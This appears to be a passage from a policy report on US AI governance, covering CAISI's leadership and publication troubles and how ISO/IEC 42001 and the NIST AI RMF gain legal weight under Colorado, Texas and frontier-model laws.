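CAISI has had trouble keeping a director. In April 2026 the administration hired one and fired him within days. His replacement, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reports that NIST's director, Arvind Raman, then became acting head. Raman still held both jobs in November.

Control of the center has meanwhile shifted toward the White House. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) cited a report by The Information that the administration planned to move three senior center officials to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. Lutnick had reportedly invited Kratsios and Cairncross to co-manage the center about six months earlier. A White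 House official attributed the move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department.

ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story from November 8, described a looser arrangement in which officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Both accounts rely on unnamed officials, and the White House did not answer the AP's specific questions. Critics fear that political appointees could alter or suppress findings to suit the technology industry. Others expect the center to gain influence, and perhaps money, from being closer to the president.

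The worry about withheld findings predates the move. In June, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026) cited a report, again from unnamed sources, that the administration had told CAISI to stop publishing its reports on the capabilities of leading models. In August, members of Congress began asking about the missing reports.

CAISI still publishes some research, so the AP's further claim that the center "has stopped publishing its research" is too broad. CAISI has posted its assessment of GLM-5.2, a model that came out on June 16, after the reported instruction. It has also published guidance on preparing for incidents during AI training and evaluation, as well as the draft on uplift. In October, Scale released a test of chemistry risks called DualChem, the first benchmark from its partnership with the center, according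 to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). The missing results appear to be those for the leading American models, which most American companies buy. A company choosing between them can learn from CAISI how to run a good test, but not how the models performed.

The center is also small. According to ABC News, it receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets. OpenAI, one of the companies whose models it tests, has asked policymakers to give the center more money and support.

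Some members of Congress agree. On June 25, the House science committee voted unanimously for a bill to write CAISI into law and rename it the Center for AI Security and Innovation. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported that the bill would authorize $20 million a year from 2027 through 2032. The bill's sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, called that amount insufficient and offered an amendment for $100 million, but withdrew it because no one yet knew what the center's work would cost.

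The center's legal status may matter more to companies than its budget. Lutnick changed the center's name and priorities in 2025 without a vote in Congress, and without a statute, a later secretary could do the same. A developer that signs an agreement with the center cannot be sure that the people, purposes or publication rules behind the agreement will still be in place when its next model is ready.

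## How voluntary standards gain legal weight in compliance programs

Most companies will never send a model to CAISI for testing, but they encounter AI standards when a customer, a government buyer or a state attorney general asks how they control the AI they use. In response, they can cite the AI RMF or the international standard ISO/IEC 42001.

### What ISO/IEC 42001 requires

A management system is the set of policies, responsibilities and routines that an organization uses to set goals and check whether it is meeting them. Factories have long had such systems for quality, and many software companies have one for information security. ISO/IEC 42001 applies the idea to AI. BCG (2026), a consulting firm that has announced its own certificate, says the standard is designed for organizations that provide or use AI-based products. BSI's *AI management system certification* (2024), a certifier's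 brochure, describes it as a standard for managing AI development. That description is too narrow, because a company that only buys AI can also seek a certificate.

The requirements are in seven clauses:

| Clause | What the organization has to do |
|---|---|
| 4. Context | Decide which parts of its business and which AI activities the system covers |
| 5. Leadership | Adopt an AI policy and make people responsible for it |
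| 6. Planning | Assess and treat AI risks, assess effects on people and society, and set objectives |
| 7. Support | Provide resources, competent staff and records |
| 8. Operation | Carry out the plans, and repeat the assessments regularly and after major changes |
| 9. Performance evaluation | Monitor results, run internal audits and have senior managers review the system |
| 10. Improvement | Correct failures and deal with their causes |

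An annex lists 38 controls, or specific safeguards, on matters such as data quality, information for users and dealings with suppliers. A company first decides which controls it needs to address its risks, then checks the annex for any it has missed. It records the result in a "statement of applicability," which must justify including or leaving out each control. The company with the job-screening tool, for instance, could leave out some development controls because the vendor built the tool, but it would have to record that reason.

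To get a certificate, a company sets the scope, runs the system for a while and audits itself. An outside auditor reviews the documents first, then interviews staff and samples records to check whether the company follows its written procedures. The company corrects any failures the auditor finds. A certificate normally lasts three years, with a shorter audit each year.

The certificate doesn't show that any particular AI system is accurate, fair or safe. It covers only the scope the company chose, meaning the business units, AI tools and suppliers it decided to include (ISO Quality Services, 2026). A company could certify its research department and leave out its hiring tool. Even ISO Quality Services, a certifier, says that certification "doesn't remove every risk." A customer who sees a certificate should therefore ask for the scope and the statement of applicability.

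| | AI RMF | ISO/IEC 42001 |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the text | Free | ISO sells copies |
| Form | Outcomes from which an organization may choose | Requirements an organization must meet to conform |
| Leaving something out | Allowed without explanation | Allowed for controls in the annex, with a written reason |
| Outside certificate | NIST offers none | Available from independent auditors |
| Fixed limit on acceptable risk | None | None |

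The last row matters most because, under either text, the company decides how much risk is acceptable, although an ISO auditor can at least ask how it decided.

Covington has written little about ISO/IEC 42001 and seems never to have devoted a post to it. It doesn't mention the standard in its posts on the 2025 Texas law and Colorado's 2026 draft bill, though the Colorado law that the bill would replace named it twice. Much of the advice to get certified comes from companies that sell certification.

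### Colorado's reward for following a framework

Colorado was the first state to pass a comprehensive AI law, and its legislators wrote both texts into it. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) covered AI that makes, or is a substantial factor in making, important decisions on matters such as jobs, housing and loans. It required developers and deployers to use reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination, meaning unlawful differences in treatment or impact that result from using an AI system.

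A company could earn a rebuttable presumption, under which a court would assume it had used reasonable care unless the attorney general proved otherwise. To earn it, a deployer had to meet a list of duties, including a risk management program, yearly impact assessments, notices to consumers and a way to appeal. The frameworks affected only the risk management program, which had to be reasonable in light of the AI RMF, ISO/IEC 42001 or an equivalent, and of the company's size, AI systems and data.

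A deployer that never notified consumers would not have earned the presumption of reasonable care, even with an excellent risk management program. Some summaries made the presumption sound easier to earn. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026), for example, describes deployers as able to demonstrate reasonable care by maintaining a program consistent with the AI RMF. Developers had no duty to run a risk program, so their presumption didn't depend on a framework.

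The frameworks mattered more directly to the affirmative defense, which defeats liability even if a violation occurred. The company had to discover and cure the violation through user feedback, adversarial testing or internal review. It also had to otherwise comply with both the latest AI RMF and ISO/IEC 42001, although either one was enough for the risk program. Instead of those two, it could comply with another recognized framework at least about as strict as the Act, or with one the attorney general had designated. In each case, the company had to prove that it met the requirements.

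NYU's *Recently Enacted AI Law in Colorado*, a post that recommends AI governance programs, warned that companies might struggle to use this protection because the frameworks are so detailed. With the AI RMF, part of the problem is instead its flexibility. NIST lets organizations choose among the subcategories, so it's hard to say when a company "complies." Because Colorado's legislators referred to the latest version, a rewrite by NIST would have changed what counted as a defense under the state's law.

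Both protections applied only in cases the attorney general brought under the Act. A rejected job applicant suing under existing discrimination law would not have had to overcome either.

### The narrower Texas defense

The Texas Responsible AI Governance Act took effect on January 1, 2026. For private companies, it mainly bans certain intentional uses of AI, such as encouraging self-harm or discriminating unlawfully. The enforcement rules are in the Texas Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Protection* (2025). Every defendant starts with a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care, whether or not it follows a framework.

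A company escapes liability for a violation if it discovers the violation through feedback, testing, following state agency guidelines or an internal review. Only discovery through an internal review also requires the company to substantially comply with the latest Generative AI Profile or another recognized framework.

Covington's *Texas Enacts AI Consumer Protection Law* (Inside Privacy, 2025) correctly ties the framework to the internal review and names the right NIST document. Morgan Lewis' *Texas Joins the Emerging Landscape of State-Level AI Governance* (2025) instead lists substantial compliance with the AI RMF as a standalone defense. A client relying on that list could think a good program excuses a violation the company never discovered.

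Covington's post omits the presumption that every defendant receives. It also mentions penalties for failing to cure a violation, but not that companies have 60 days after a notice to do so. Most companies would benefit more from these two protections than from the framework defense, which has limited value because the bans require intent. If a tool accidentally rejects more older applicants, this alone doesn't prove a violation in Texas.

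A risk program may be more useful before any lawsuit. Texas law lets the attorney general respond to a consumer complaint by demanding descriptions of an AI system's purpose, data, performance metrics, known limitations and monitoring. A company that had worked through the AI RMF or ISO/IEC 42001 would have most of this on file. The defense still appears to apply, since the Texas Legislature doesn't meet again in regular session until January 2027.

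### Colorado's reversal

Colorado has dropped the approach. Governor Jared Polis asked for changes when he signed the 2024 Act. Legislators couldn't agree on major amendments in 2025 and postponed the Act's start from February 1 to June 30, 2026. On March 17, 2026, Polis released a working group's draft replacement.

Covington (2026) told clients that the draft would repeal the duty of care and end the requirements for impact assessments, incident reports and risk management. The lawyers called its future "far from certain" but suggested that President Trump's order against state AI laws might help it or other amendments pass. This was a fair reading, and legislators passed a bill within two months. Covington did not mention that companies would also lose their legal benefit for following the AI RMF or ISO/IEC 42001.

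The AI company xAI sued in April to block the 2024 Act, and the attorney general agreed to delay enforcement. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) quotes the resulting federal court order. The order bars him from enforcing the Act, or any replacement passed in the same session, for violations that occur up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for a preliminary injunction. The court had not decided whether the Act was lawful.

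Legislators then adopted the working group's proposal almost word for word, according to Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* (2026). Polis signed the bill on May 14. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) does not require companies to run a risk program, names no framework, and drops the presumption and the affirmative defense. Companies will instead have to tell people when an automated tool materially influences an important decision about them. After an adverse outcome, they must explain the decision within 30 days, let the person correct inaccurate data, and offer human review where commercially reasonable.

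Section 5 of Colorado's new AI law delays the repeal of the 2024 Act until January 1, 2027, six months after the Act's start date. On a literal reading, the Act's duties have therefore applied since June 30, although Morrison Foerster's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* (2026) concludes that the Act will not take effect. The practical risk is small, because only the attorney general could enforce those duties and the court order prevents him from doing so. Still, a company has reason to keep its records from those six months.

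A company that had built its program for the old law did not waste all of that work. Shook's lawyers note that the procedures are now optional and that a company may keep them as good governance. Some have a more definite use:

- An inventory of AI systems shows which ones will require notices in 2027.
- Staff who were trained to handle appeals can carry out the human reviews.
- Impact assessments and test results can matter in a discrimination lawsuit, where Colorado will now divide fault between developer and deployer according to their share of the blame.
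- The same program can support the internal-review defense in Texas.

Test results can also hurt. A company that measured a 30% error rate and did nothing would have written the other side's best evidence.

In *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026), EPIC, a privacy group, criticizes the law replacing Colorado's 2024 Act for exempting many industries and giving people no right to sue. The 2024 Act didn't let individuals sue either. For job applicants, the more important change may be that the state no longer requires companies to look for discrimination before it happens.

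### Frontier-model laws

States have treated developers of the most advanced models differently, asking them to explain which standards they use. Covington reported in its August 2024 post that California's legislature had passed Senate Bill 1047, an early bill that would have gone further by requiring annual third-party audits for developers of the largest models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

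Under Senate Bill 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025, large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The framework must describe how they incorporate national and international standards and the industry's agreed best practices. Developers can choose the standards, but they may not make materially false or misleading statements about following their own framework. A developer that promises to follow a voluntary standard may therefore face state enforcement if it lies about doing so.

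New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act that December, after agreeing with legislators to bring it closer to California's law. Illinois has gone further by requiring audits. Audits need criteria, and an audit against a developer's own framework could show that the developer followed it, but not that the framework was adequate. ISO/IEC 42001 wouldn't help much in judging adequacy, because it contains no tests for dangerous capabilities.

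### Federal purchasing

The government can also make voluntary guidance binding on its suppliers alone by writing it into purchasing requirements. On August 21, 2024, NIST released a draft of its Digital Identity Guidelines, which cover how organizations check that people online are who they claim to be. Covington reported that companies providing this service to the federal government would have to implement the AI RMF if they used AI. They would also have to document each use of AI, disclose how they trained and tested their models, and consult a separate NIST publication on bias.

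Covington's summary identifies who would have these duties but doesn't discuss what "implement" would mean. Two suppliers could do very different things and both say they had implemented the framework. A supplier would be wise to record what it chose and why, especially since a false claim of compliance could lead to a False Claims Act case. NIST issued the final guidelines in 2025, so a supplier bidding now should look to that text and its contract for its duties instead of the draft.

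### Is a recognized framework worth adopting?

One objection is that certificates reward paperwork. The company picks the scope, sets its own risk limits and pays the auditor. Shook's lawyers make a related complaint about Colorado's old law. They contrast the new law's clear rules with "papering defenses" through assessments and frameworks under the old one.

The best reply is that paperwork can force decisions. Someone has to sign the risk assessment, and an auditor who finds that managers ignored a bad test result can withhold the certificate. This is a good argument for testing AI tools and keeping records, but a weaker one for buying a certificate. Neither Colorado's 2024 Act nor the Texas law requires one. Both refer to complying with a framework, which a company can try to prove with its own records.

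A legislature can also take away the legal benefit. Colorado's did so two years after offering it, before any company could use it. A company that had paid for certification only to gain that defense lost much of what it paid for. Texas legislators could do the same in their next session.

Defenders of the advice can answer that most of the money pays for work with other uses, as it did in Colorado. ISO Quality Services, which has an interest in saying so, reports that more customers want to know how companies control AI. Still, contracts are probably the most durable reason to get certified, because a customer whose contract requires a certificate can insist on it whatever a legislature does. A company without such customers would do better to start with the free AI RMF and spend the money on testing the tools it uses for important decisions.
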